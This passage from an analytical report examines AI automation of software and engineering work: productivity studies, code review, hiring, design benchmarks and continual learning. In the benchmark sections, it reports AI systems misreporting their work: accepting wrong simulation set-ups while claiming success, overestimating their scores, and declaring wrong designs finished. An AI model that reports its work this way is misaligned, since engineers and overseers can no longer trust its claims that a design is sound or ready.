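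In its publicity, GitHub said that one engineer and a team of agents moved the Copilot runtime to Rust. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and built the code that lets other software use the new version. He also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. The migration left some old code in place. The command-line tool's terminal interface was still in TypeScript when GitHub (2026) announced in August that the tool ran on the new runtime.

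### Why rewrites suit current methods

In a rewrite, the old program defines what the new one should do. An agent can give both versions the same input and compare the results, so nobody has to write down every requirement first. Bun was especially suitable because its tests were in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. The tests made more than a million checks on each platform. Rust's compiler caught further errors before the tests ran.

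Rewriting software to pass a set of tests is very similar to a training task in reinforcement learning. The work is also easy to divide among many agents, since each can take a different file or failing test. A rewrite that would take a person a very long time can therefore consist of short steps with quick feedback for the AI.

sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* describes a smaller example, a copy of the web framework Next.js called vinext. One engineer produced it in about a week with roughly $1,100 of AI use. It covered 94% of the original's programming interface, and its developers named a well-specified target as one of four conditions that the project depended on.

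New products rarely come with such a target. Teams often find out by trial and error how an interface should feel or whether a feature needs to exist, to take two examples from Engineer's Codex. Even an old program is an incomplete specification, because users may depend on behaviour that nobody documented or tested. The two ports are good evidence that AI can take over very large coding jobs, but weaker evidence about projects in which people still have to work out what they want.

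### METR's trial and its follow-up

By the end of 2024, developers in the United States were using AI to write about a third of new software functions, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which summarises a study of 30 million Python code contributions. Less experienced programmers used AI the most, but only experienced ones became more productive.

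In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each of 246 tasks. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The developers used models from early 2025, so the trial is now mainly a historical result, but it remains a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

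METR started a larger trial later in 2025. In February 2026 it reported that developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new participants took 4% less. The margins of error for both estimates included no effect and a slight slowdown. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. METR decided to redesign the experiment because it was becoming hard to get a random sample of tasks.

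### A company that doubled its pull requests

Agents have since become an everyday tool. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from 3.2 million users in June 2026. The average session contained about 59 calls to a model, because an agent works through many steps after each request.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI tools affected the output of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technical chief told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of them.

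Other changes at the company could have caused part of this increase. To account for them, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold at the level of use in April 2026. If developers worked the same hours and the pull requests stayed comparable, AI saved about 32% of the time spent on each one. Two stricter methods gave increases of 14–18%, although they may underestimate an effect that grows with use. Output rose by 12% when a developer started using AI and had nearly doubled after about nine months.

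The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so engineers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer working time explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, which suggests quality did not fall noticeably, though this crude measure misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

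Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller effect could have been due to chance. Older programs contain more undocumented decisions, which may explain both this gap and why the experienced developers METR studied in 2025 gained so little. However, the company's newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the gap.

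He et al. regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company they studied already favoured AI, set no limit on spending and had many new repositories. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, which is still small compared with an engineer's salary.

### Code review and human steering

The extra code created more work for reviewers. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review spread from 19% of pull requests to 84%. AI also took over part of the reviewing, but it is hard to tell whether it reviewed as well as people had or the company accepted less scrutiny.

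Open-source AI projects show a similar but less clear change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (*Comprehension Audits*, 2026) covers more than 2,000 repositories and finds traces of AI in 17% of recent pull requests. This is a minimum, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without these traces. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors suitably. Among developers who run fleets of agents, human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

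Microsoft let a Copilot agent work for ten months on the main repository of .NET, a platform that many other programs depend on. According to a summary by daily.dev, the team accepted 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests. The success rate was 85% for cleaning up and removing code but 55% for improving performance. Better setup instructions raised the overall rate from 42% to about 71%, so some of the early failures came from poor preparation. The agent did well on narrow, mechanical tasks and struggled with decisions about the overall design.

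Even at Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). The share of code written by AI therefore greatly overstates how much AI does unaided. The 88% figure doesn't measure how much of the work people still do, because a one-sentence correction counts the same as a day of joint debugging.

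### From code to finished products

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the effect of AI from writing code to the finished product. The study combined GitHub activity and AI usage records for more than 100,000 developers and compared similar developers before and after they adopted a tool. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved code changes, by 40%. Interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents to 180%.

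The gains shrank at each later stage of development. MIT Sloan reports that the developers started 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. The drop is steeper when measured from lines of code. For one generation of tools, Quartz (2026) reports increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in code submitted for review and 20% in releases.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, of which 40 are coding in the broad sense of writing, fixing and testing code. If AI makes coding *s* times as fast and nothing else changes, a team's output rises by this factor:

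Output = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/s)

| Coding becomes | Hours per product | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 80 | 1.25-fold |
| 5 times as fast | 68 | 1.47-fold |
| 10 times as fast | 64 | 1.56-fold |
| Free | 60 | 1.67-fold |

Once coding is ten times as fast, making it instant adds little output. To double output, the team would also have to cut 10 of the 60 hours it spends on other work. For a tenfold increase, it would have to cut 50. Faster coding can also add work elsewhere. If review took 5 of those 60 hours and AI-written code doubled that, instant coding would raise output only 1.54-fold.

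The formula fits the study's results fairly well. If coding became 2.8 times as fast, matching the 180% increase in commits, the formula predicts a 35% rise in output, close to the 30% increase in releases. The match is partly luck, because developers may also have made smaller commits or started projects that they never released. If developers worked no extra hours for the 30% increase, AI saved about 23% of the time spent on each release.

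The limit of 1.67 doesn't account for code sometimes replacing other work, as when an engineer builds three quick prototypes instead of holding a long meeting about which design to choose. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers use only about 2.5% more of it per hour of human work. If the same elasticity applies between coding and the other tasks, the limit for free coding in a standard economic model rises to 0.6^(−4/3), or about 2, which means the other tasks would still limit output.

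They also found a moderate increase in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. This is a reason to doubt that the additional software was as valuable as the old, although people have limited time for apps, so total use might not have risen even if the new ones were just as good. The finding is also weak evidence about tools that companies build for their own staff.

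These bottlenecks are not permanent. Agents already test and review code, and each further task they take over raises the limit on output. If AI handled everything except requirements, meetings and other contact with colleagues, which took about 44% of working time in the Microsoft survey, output could rise 2.3-fold. Smaller teams would also need fewer meetings, so the gain could be larger. To automate most engineering hours, AI would have to take over more than coding, debugging and testing, which together account for less than half of them.

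### Employment and hiring

A company that saves a third of its engineering hours can employ fewer engineers or build more software. The clearest early sign of job losses is among the youngest developers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records and found that the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers kept growing.

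One would expect this if AI first replaced the small, well-defined coding tasks that companies used to give beginners. The Python study also found that only experienced programmers gained from AI, which would make them more attractive to employers. But at the company He and colleagues studied, junior and senior engineers gained similar amounts, so this explanation may not hold for newer tools.

Software hiring was also falling for other reasons. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then made expansion more expensive. Job advertisements for developers on the website Indeed started to fall in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and were about a third below their pre-pandemic level in mid-2025. By early 2026 they were 11% higher than a year earlier, according to the trading firm Citadel Securities, even though coding agents had become much better.

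The recovery suggests that cheaper software has so far led companies to want more of it. If AI raises each engineer's output by 46%, employment stays the same as long as companies want 46% more software. If output rises tenfold, they would have to want ten times as much. Employment can therefore stay level for years while AI takes over a growing share of the work, which makes it a late and unreliable measure of automation.

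## Would automation of software extend to the engineering of physical things?

Automation would probably extend to much of the desk work in other branches of engineering, but later and less completely than in software. A general-purpose model can already improve a physical design when a simulator scores the result. But these simulators are slower and less exact than software tests, and some of an engineer's decisions have no quick check. About half of American engineers work in software, so whether AI automates most engineering work may depend on how much of the other half's work it can do.

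### How many engineers work in software

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the number of employees in each occupation in May 2025. The table combines its figures for software workers, including testers and web designers, with those for all other engineers.

| Field | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 2,150,380 | 54.4% |
| Industrial, including health and safety | 387,190 | 9.8% |
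| Civil | 367,840 | 9.3% |
| Mechanical | 296,810 | 7.5% |
| Electrical and electronics | 295,650 | 7.5% |
| Computer hardware | 76,660 | 1.9% |
| Aerospace | 67,710 | 1.7% |
| Chemical | 21,070 | 0.5% |
| Other engineers | 287,810 | 7.3% |

Software's share falls to 51% if only developers and testers count as software engineers, and to 48% if only developers do. Under the broader definition, weighting workers by average pay raises the share to 58%, because software workers earn more.

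If AI took over 80% of the hours in software and none elsewhere, it would automate 44% of all engineering hours on the broad count. To pass half, it would also need to automate 14% of the hours in the other branches, or 22% if only developers count as software engineers.

These shares are unlikely to change much by 2032. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects 10% growth in those jobs from 2025 to 2035. The bureau's *Force, mass, mechanisms, and vectors* (2026) projects job growth of 11% for industrial engineers, 9% for mechanical engineers and 5% for civil engineers from 2024 to 2034.

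The branches also differ greatly in their share of the total. Chemical plants are among the hardest things to test on a computer, but there are so few chemical engineers that failing to automate their work would hardly affect the result. Civil and industrial engineers together make up 19% of the total.

### Chip design

Reinforcement learning works best when a model can make many attempts, a computer can check each one quickly, and developers have existing examples to turn into tasks. Digital chip design meets these conditions almost as well as software does. Engineers describe the circuit in code, and a simulator runs it on test inputs. Formal verification tools can also prove that a circuit has a required property for every possible input.

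A simulator alone has not been enough, though. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks from nine fields, graded automatically and often by simulation. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall pass rate, 34%. The best model passed 47% of the time on digital hardware, but every model failed all five analog chip tasks. Analog circuits work with continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros, so a change that strengthens the signal may also add noise or use more power.

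When the models could see the simulation results and revise their designs up to ten times, o3's pass rate rose to almost 60% on a subset of 71 tasks. The models still failed the analog tasks. The main causes of the failures that Guo and colleagues examined were missing knowledge of the field and violated constraints, while arithmetic errors made up 9% or less. These models are now old, and five analog tasks are too few to show that newer models can't do analog design.

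Chip designs also have to work once manufactured, and making a test chip takes months. The industry has therefore invested heavily in simulation, which provides better graders for AI's work in chip design than exist in most physical engineering.

### Structures and machines

Mechanical and structural engineers use finite-element simulation, which divides a part into small pieces and calculates how each one deforms under load. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra use this method to improve a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open. The model could change about 1,650 values in the computer-aided design (CAD) file, but it could run only 15 simulations, each taking about two hours.

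GPT-6 Astra reduced the strain in the stent's bends by 32%, and the model calls cost $19. Tosca, an industrial program for optimising shapes, reduced it by about 10% with the same number of simulations. Tosca moves the surface in small steps, whereas GPT-6 Astra changed the proportions of the whole design.

Two hours per simulation is acceptable for one design project but expensive for training. In Greenblatt's estimate for software, a model makes 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard task. If each attempt used 15 two-hour simulations and a processor cost $1 an hour, simulation would cost $3,000 to $30,000 per task. An AI company could pay that for thousands of tasks, but a million would cost $3–30 billion. Each attempt would also take 30 hours if the simulations ran one after another. The stent simulations mostly ran that way because the group had to share its software licences with colleagues.

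Faster simulations are usually less accurate. The stent simulations covered only the expansion of the stent. When Starostina and colleagues checked an earlier design in a more complete model, which took 17 to 39 hours per run, the design reduced strain by 14% instead of 25%. Almost half of the apparent gain had disappeared, and the check was itself a simulation. Training an AI on the faster simulator would reward it for all of such a gain, including the part that exists only in the simulator.

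Someone also has to decide what to simulate. *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026) points out that a computer can check the calculation, but there is no equivalent of a test suite to check decisions about how people will use an object, where it is supported, what loads it carries and what it is made of. The paper's agent made these decisions for 50 objects, such as a park bench and a hammer, taking an average of 6.5 minutes and $1.30 per object.

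Two panels of AI models graded the results because there was no answer key. Both panels gave the agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 high grades for the supports and loads of 24 objects and for the materials of 19. The panels agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, so their grades would be a poor reward for reinforcement learning. For the stent, a person wrote the simulation set-up because weaker models had accepted wrong set-ups and reported success.

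Records of physical engineering are also often less complete than those of software. Text2CAD, a public collection, has 170,000 CAD models, and *WingBench* (2026) provides lift and drag results for 6,241 wing evaluations. But a finished CAD file rarely shows what the customer asked for, which designs the engineer rejected or how the part later failed. Software projects often record this information in their issues, code history and tests.

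### Process plants and construction

The final test of a chemical plant or a building site is physical. Simulators can estimate flows, temperatures and loads, but they may miss deposits that build up in a real pipe, or soil that is weaker between two boreholes than at either one. A model can make eight attempts at fixing a software bug in parallel within minutes or hours, but if one run of a pilot plant takes a week, eight runs take about two months.

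Developers could still train models on simulations and old project records, and run physical tests only on the most promising designs. Human engineers learn and work in roughly this way, without having to build large numbers of structures first. But many separate firms own the records and have commercial and legal reasons not to share them.

### What current models score

The best recent scores in physical engineering are not obviously worse than those in software. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Five tasks were physical: three on rebuilding parts in CAD, one on sizing concrete buildings and one on designing an electric aircraft. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting design, and 100% is an estimate of the best achievable result. Claude Fable 5.2 came first in every field. The second-best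 model scored 57.3% in physical engineering and 49.7% in software.

This doesn't mean that physical engineering is easier for AI, because Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading model already did well and set the 100% mark differently for different tasks. The drop in score between the test cases the model could see and the hidden ones is a more useful comparison. It averaged 13 points in physical engineering and 20 in software. So on these five tasks, the evidence available during design was at least as good a guide to performance on hidden cases as software tests are.

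Some of the failures would still be serious in practice. Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt two example parts perfectly from their drawings, but it scored 14% on a similar hidden flange and 0% on a bracket. Only one of 112 attempts at the aircraft reached the 100% mark. Across all fields, the models overestimated their scores on the hidden cases by an average of 21 points, so an engineer could not trust a model's report that a design was ready without checking it.

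Models do much worse when they have to use several professional programs. EngiWorld contains 1,301 tasks in 26 programs, and Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *EngiWorld*, tested seven models on 306 of them. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 44.7 out of 100. The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second, show how much the type of work matters:

| Type of work | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|
| Drawing parts in CAD | 42.6 |
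| Engineering simulation | 33.5 |
| Digital models of buildings | 24.5 |
| Preparing parts for manufacture | at most 12.5 |

Only 6 of 168 attempts succeeded on tasks that required passing a design through several programs. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into the next program. In another, the agent applied a pressure where the task called for a force. Ordinary mistakes like these can ruin every later step.

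Much of this difficulty came from the prescribed software rather than the engineering. For four of the tasks, Gao and colleagues also let the models choose their own programs and checked only the final design. The models then succeeded in 13 of 28 attempts, compared with none of 28 when they had to follow the prescribed steps. But a firm that can't change its software would not get this benefit, and engineers often have to deliver files in the format a client or supplier uses.

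The models also did poorly at design under constraints. When they tried to optimise a design, such as by reducing a part's weight, 73% of attempts scored zero, often because the result broke a requirement. Most failures by the two strongest models came from declaring the work finished when it was wrong. Those two were a generation behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models would probably score higher.

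Designing things with moving parts is harder still. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and two other models to design 46 kinds of mechanism, from clamps to alarm clocks, and tested the results in a physics simulator. At least one model succeeded on 34 of them, but even the strongest model solved only 5 of the 15 most complex. All four did worst on mechanisms that depend on contact and friction. Detailed feedback from structured physical tests raised GPT-6 Astra's successes from 8 to 22.

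None of these benchmarks has a category for process plants or for planning a factory's production. Industrial engineers are the largest group outside software, so the evidence is weakest for the work that would most affect the count.

### Does skill carry over from software?

The stent is the best argument that general ability carries over to physical engineering. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, yet with a small budget it outperformed a program made for shape optimisation. It wrote design files and its own analysis code, so its programming skill was directly useful. Claude Fable 5.2's lead in all four fields of OWE-Bench also suggests that they draw on a common ability. If this is right, a company that trains models mainly on software will get models that can do much of mechanical and structural design without a separate effort.

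The opposing argument is that every branch of engineering needs its own data and simulators. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 on EngiWorld's tasks when it could type commands, the second-highest score, but only 2.0 when it had to use a mouse and screen. Its general ability did not make up for a missing practical skill. Models that write excellent code are also weak at handling contact, friction and manufacturing. Developers can build environments for each of these, but a branch with 20,000 engineers is a much smaller market than software.

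An experiment on the stent suggests how the two arguments fit together. Starostina and colleagues secretly shuffled the strain results among the stent's bends. The model then predicted the highest strains where the false results showed them, and its changes no longer targeted the bends under the most strain. It could use general knowledge to interpret the results and propose a redesign, but it still needed accurate results for that particular part. Better general models will therefore probably need less training in each branch of engineering, but they will still need good simulators and measurements.

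### Site visits, prototypes and legal responsibility

Even an excellent designer has to check the actual condition of a site or device. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Architectural and Engineering Managers* describes civil engineers as supervising construction and maintenance as well as planning and design, and mechanical engineers as building and testing devices. An AI could study photographs and sensor readings from a site, but someone has to collect them, and an important crack may be hidden behind a panel. Parts that arrive late or out of tolerance from suppliers create similar work.

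Building and testing prototypes limits how quickly a project can move. Suppose a product needs four rounds of work, each with six weeks of design and six weeks of manufacture and testing, for a total of 48 weeks. Instant design would cut this to 24 weeks. If better simulation also halved the number of rounds, the project would take 12 weeks, but better models would not shorten the remaining tests. These delays lengthen projects more than they add to engineers' working hours, since an engineer can work on something else while a machine runs a fatigue test.

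The law also requires a person to take responsibility for some engineering work. American states generally require a licensed professional engineer to seal the plans for buildings, bridges and other public works. The engineer must have supervised the work and can lose their licence or be sued for negligence. Many engineers who design products for manufacturers don't need a licence, but their employers are still liable for defects.

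Licensing would not necessarily prevent AI from doing most of the work. If a bridge design takes 1,000 hours and a licensed engineer can responsibly check an AI's version in 150, AI could legally replace 85% of the human hours. But if models remain as overconfident as they were in OWE-Bench, the engineer might have to repeat much of the analysis. Regulators and insurers could also demand years of evidence before they accept a lighter review, so better models alone may not reduce the checking by 2032.

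### How much of the work happens at a desk

The strongest argument against these limits is that many engineers spend much of their time on drawings, calculations, specifications and reports, all of which a model can produce. Architects similarly spend much of their time in offices, where they develop plans and meet clients and engineers, though they also visit construction sites, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But some desk work depends on what happens elsewhere. For example, an engineer may need to see a failed part before revising a calculation.

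The forecast doesn't require AI to take over all of this desk work. If desk work makes up 60% of the hours in physical engineering and AI takes over half of it, AI automates 30% of the hours in those branches. If AI also automates 70% of the hours in software, the total is 52% of all engineering hours on the broad count, or 49% if only developers count as software engineers.

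## Which parts of the work might current methods never learn?

Current methods are least likely to learn skills that matter in only one workplace and judgments that nobody can check for years. More training compute does not directly solve either problem. Developers have partial remedies for both, and some of these improve with more compute. "Never" is therefore probably too strong for most of the work, but current methods may not learn a good deal of it by 2032.

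### Dwarkesh Patel's argument about learning on the job

An engineer who joins a software company spends months learning which parts of the program are fragile, which tests fail for no good reason and whom to ask about billing. A language model starts each session without this knowledge unless someone supplies it. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this is the main gap between models and human workers.

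AI companies pay for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that otherwise AI that can replace people was still some way off. The spending suggested to him that the companies expect models to keep learning poorly on the job.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because companies would train their models on common tools even if the models learned quickly. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach such a tool once, during training, instead of again for every customer. His argument therefore rests on skills that few workplaces share.

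Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares slides differently and nobody would build a training pipeline for every such task in every laboratory. A person learns the task from a few explanations. Engineers face similar problems, such as deciding whether an odd reading from a particular pump means a worn bearing or a loose sensor.

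Patel also took AI companies' low revenue as evidence that their models lack abilities that workers have, rather than that adoption is slow. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, about 10,000 times what AI companies earned when he wrote. That ratio has fallen quickly to a few hundred for Anthropic alone, which now earns about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate.

Patel expected AI companies to make significant progress on continual learning by 2030, but thought it might be 5 to 10 years before models could learn on the job as well as people do. That range, from late 2030 to late 2035, includes 2032. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, shared Patel's concern, while Amodei was more optimistic.

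### Long context and notes

An agent can keep what it learns in two places, which *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark by researchers and more than 50 professionals, describes with this formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, s is everything the agent keeps outside them, such as notes, and e is new experience. U is the procedure that updates θ and s. Most current agents update only s.

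The simplest method is to keep all past work in the context window, the text a model can consult while it works. If a new employee takes six months to become productive, a large enough window could hold a record of those six months. Patel's later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), explains why memory is an obstacle. Meta's Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its context, but it has 0.075 bits of parameters for each token of its training text, about 35 million times less.

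If an engineer reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day, keeping six months of that text in a model's context would take about 4 terabytes, at least a fifth of the memory in a current Nvidia rack, for a single user. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so a recording of the engineer's screen over 1,000 working hours would take 320 terabytes. Newer designs store context more compactly, but models also tend to perform worse when the context is very long. Amodei told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then let customers use longer ones.

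Notes take much less space. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes and long context will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because newer models use both more skilfully. Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and write tips for the next beginner. The comparison is too pessimistic for much of engineering, where a note such as "never restart the billing service at the end of the month" contains everything a newcomer needs. It fits the pump example better, because an experienced engineer may be unable to explain how a bad reading looks different.

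Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents gain from experience. In one of the benchmark's six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. They ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated:

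Gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history in its context, gained 25.4% on average. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept its own notes instead. The most expensive memory system, running on GPT-5.4, gained only 8.6%. Agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong. In the software engineering task, where they could have learned the layout of a codebase, the best system gained almost nothing. This makes automating maintenance work look harder, but it is one task with models from early 2026, and Asawa and colleagues did not test methods that update the model's parameters.

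*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models on longer work. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments from one workplace. In one task, a team has built a chip around an old version of an open processor design. The agent lists the later fixes that affect the chip, investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security and writes a notice of known faults for customers. It must meet every marking criterion for one assignment before starting the next. With one chance to revise after feedback, Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 48% of all assignments and all five assignments in 23% of tasks.

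The low final figure doesn't prove that the agent failed to learn. Claude Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments. It passed 66% of the second assignments it reached, then 69%, 85% and 70% of the later ones. Its pass rate didn't fall steadily, even though later assignments have more criteria, but the tasks in which it got that far were probably easier than average. The researchers also didn't run the agents with their notes erased between tasks, so it is unclear how much the notes helped.

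Results depended partly on the software that manages an agent's notes and tools. The same six models completed 28% of assignments on average with one such program and 17% with another. This supports Mowshowitz's claim in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to an earlier version of Patel's argument, that much of the problem lies in how people set up their tools.

### Putting experience into the parameters

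A company could also train a model on its own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram describe plans to do this so that a model knows a team's work as well as an employee of several years does. A small set of additional parameters can hold the changes for each customer, so customers would not each need a full copy of the model.

Careless updates can damage skills the model already has, and a single customer produces little data. Patel points out that the coding tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model from daily use, but that model is shared by all users and learns from more than 400 million requests a day. He knows of no product that learns different things for different users in this way.

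Patel considers a method called on-policy self-distillation promising. Suppose a model has a full week of its work on a project in its context. A second copy of the model, without that context, attempts the same kind of work. At each token, the training software compares the two copies' probabilities and adjusts the second copy to be more like the first. The first copy provides feedback on every token, so training needs no separate grader. But the second copy can learn only what the first one learned, and if the first held on to an early mistake, as agents did in the database task, training would make the mistake permanent.

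*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that AI that learns by updating its parameters may be closer than most people assume. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, an AI might work with someone for a week and absorb the lessons if that person approves of the result. Such a system could make automation arrive sooner, but it would not confirm the forecast that automation requires no new way of learning.

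Without a breakthrough of this kind, Nesov expects AI that trains its own successors to gain new skills only with each new release. A commenter on Patel's December essay expected updates to become monthly and then weekly. The commenter also said that tens of thousands of copies of a model could collect experience at once, so together they might learn a new job faster than a person even if they needed a thousand times as much data.

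Engineers can wait several months for a model to be retrained on a new programming language, but not on a design decision their team made yesterday. Notes can record the decision. The skills hardest to teach through retraining and notes are those that are local, change quickly and are difficult to put into words. Nobody knows how many of an engineer's hours depend on them.

### Training one skill at a time

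Supporters of the forecast can answer that AI companies can keep adding missing skills one by one, as they have already done in mathematics and coding, without needing a model that learns like a person. On this view, each new skill should cost less to add as models do more of the work of building training environments.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, compares this to expert systems, an older kind of AI for which specialists wrote down their knowledge as rules. He thinks the need for so much expert effort shows that models still lack the core of human learning. That may be true, but the method could still cover most engineering work if there are few enough skills to teach. The total cost is roughly:

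Cost = N × T × c / (1 + m)

N is the number of separate skills, T is the number of training tasks per skill, c is the cost of each task, and m is the number of other skills a model picks up when it learns one.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the compute part of c. It assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. That comes to $480 of compute, or $2,400 if developers use the task in five training runs. If building the task costs about as much again, the total cost per task, c, is roughly $5,000. If each skill takes 100 tasks and nothing carries over between skills, each skill would cost $500,000. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for 2,000 skills at that price.

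Whether a skill is worth training for $500,000 depends on how many people use it. Suppose an engineer costs $150,000 a year and spends 5% of the time on work that needs the skill. Automating that work saves $7,500 a year per engineer, so the training pays for itself within a year if 67 engineers need it. Thousands of engineers tune databases or calculate heat flow, so these skills easily meet that threshold, but interpreting the readings of one factory's pumps does not. For a skill that only one engineer needs, the training cost would have to fall almost 70-fold. That could happen if the model already had similar skills and needed one new task instead of a hundred, which would reduce the cost to $5,000.

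There would be enough compute to train a model on a very large number of tasks. Nesov calculated that three months on a gigawatt of chips, costing about $3 billion, would be enough for a billion tasks, with 16 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt. With Mechanize's longer tasks and more attempts per task, the same number of tokens would cover about 9 million tasks, or some 90,000 skills at about 100 tasks each. People could not write a billion good tasks, so models would have to write most of them.

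Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, reports in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that many researchers consider much of the training material they buy poor. He thinks the defects are fixable, and leading companies already see a clear return on the material.

Training environments are also hard to build for work that a model can't repeat. Patel argues that this is one reason AI has been slower to learn to operate ordinary programs and websites than to write code. Checking whether an order went through is easy, but a shop will block a thousand agents that practise on its checkout page, so developers have to build a copy of the site first. He expects models to get good enough at coding to build such copies themselves. But no copy will fully reproduce a negotiation with a supplier or a failure that happens in a live system once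 in five years.

### How far skills carry over

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on mathematics, and one improved at many other tasks while the other got worse. Mehta and Chen found that training on documents also helped with office work.

Skills learned on short tasks seem to carry over only partly to long ones. Patel takes Amodei's remark about context length as a hint of this, and he doubts that a model trained on many office tasks could then build a business. But Amodei was explaining why quality falls in long contexts, and his remark is weak evidence about whether planning skills carry over.

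Models have recently become much better at learning in unfamiliar settings. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a model can acquire new skills in an environment it doesn't know. The best models scored under 1% when it came out in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). This is a serious challenge to the view that models can't learn on the spot, although a puzzle environment is much smaller than a company's software.

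AI companies rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders often can't tell whether a skill carried over from other training or the company trained it directly. Results so far suggest that general habits, such as checking one's own work and trying another approach after a failure, carry over better than practical knowledge of a particular program. If this pattern holds, developers would not need to train a model separately for every workplace, because a model with good habits could get much of the local knowledge from notes.

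### Goals without a grader

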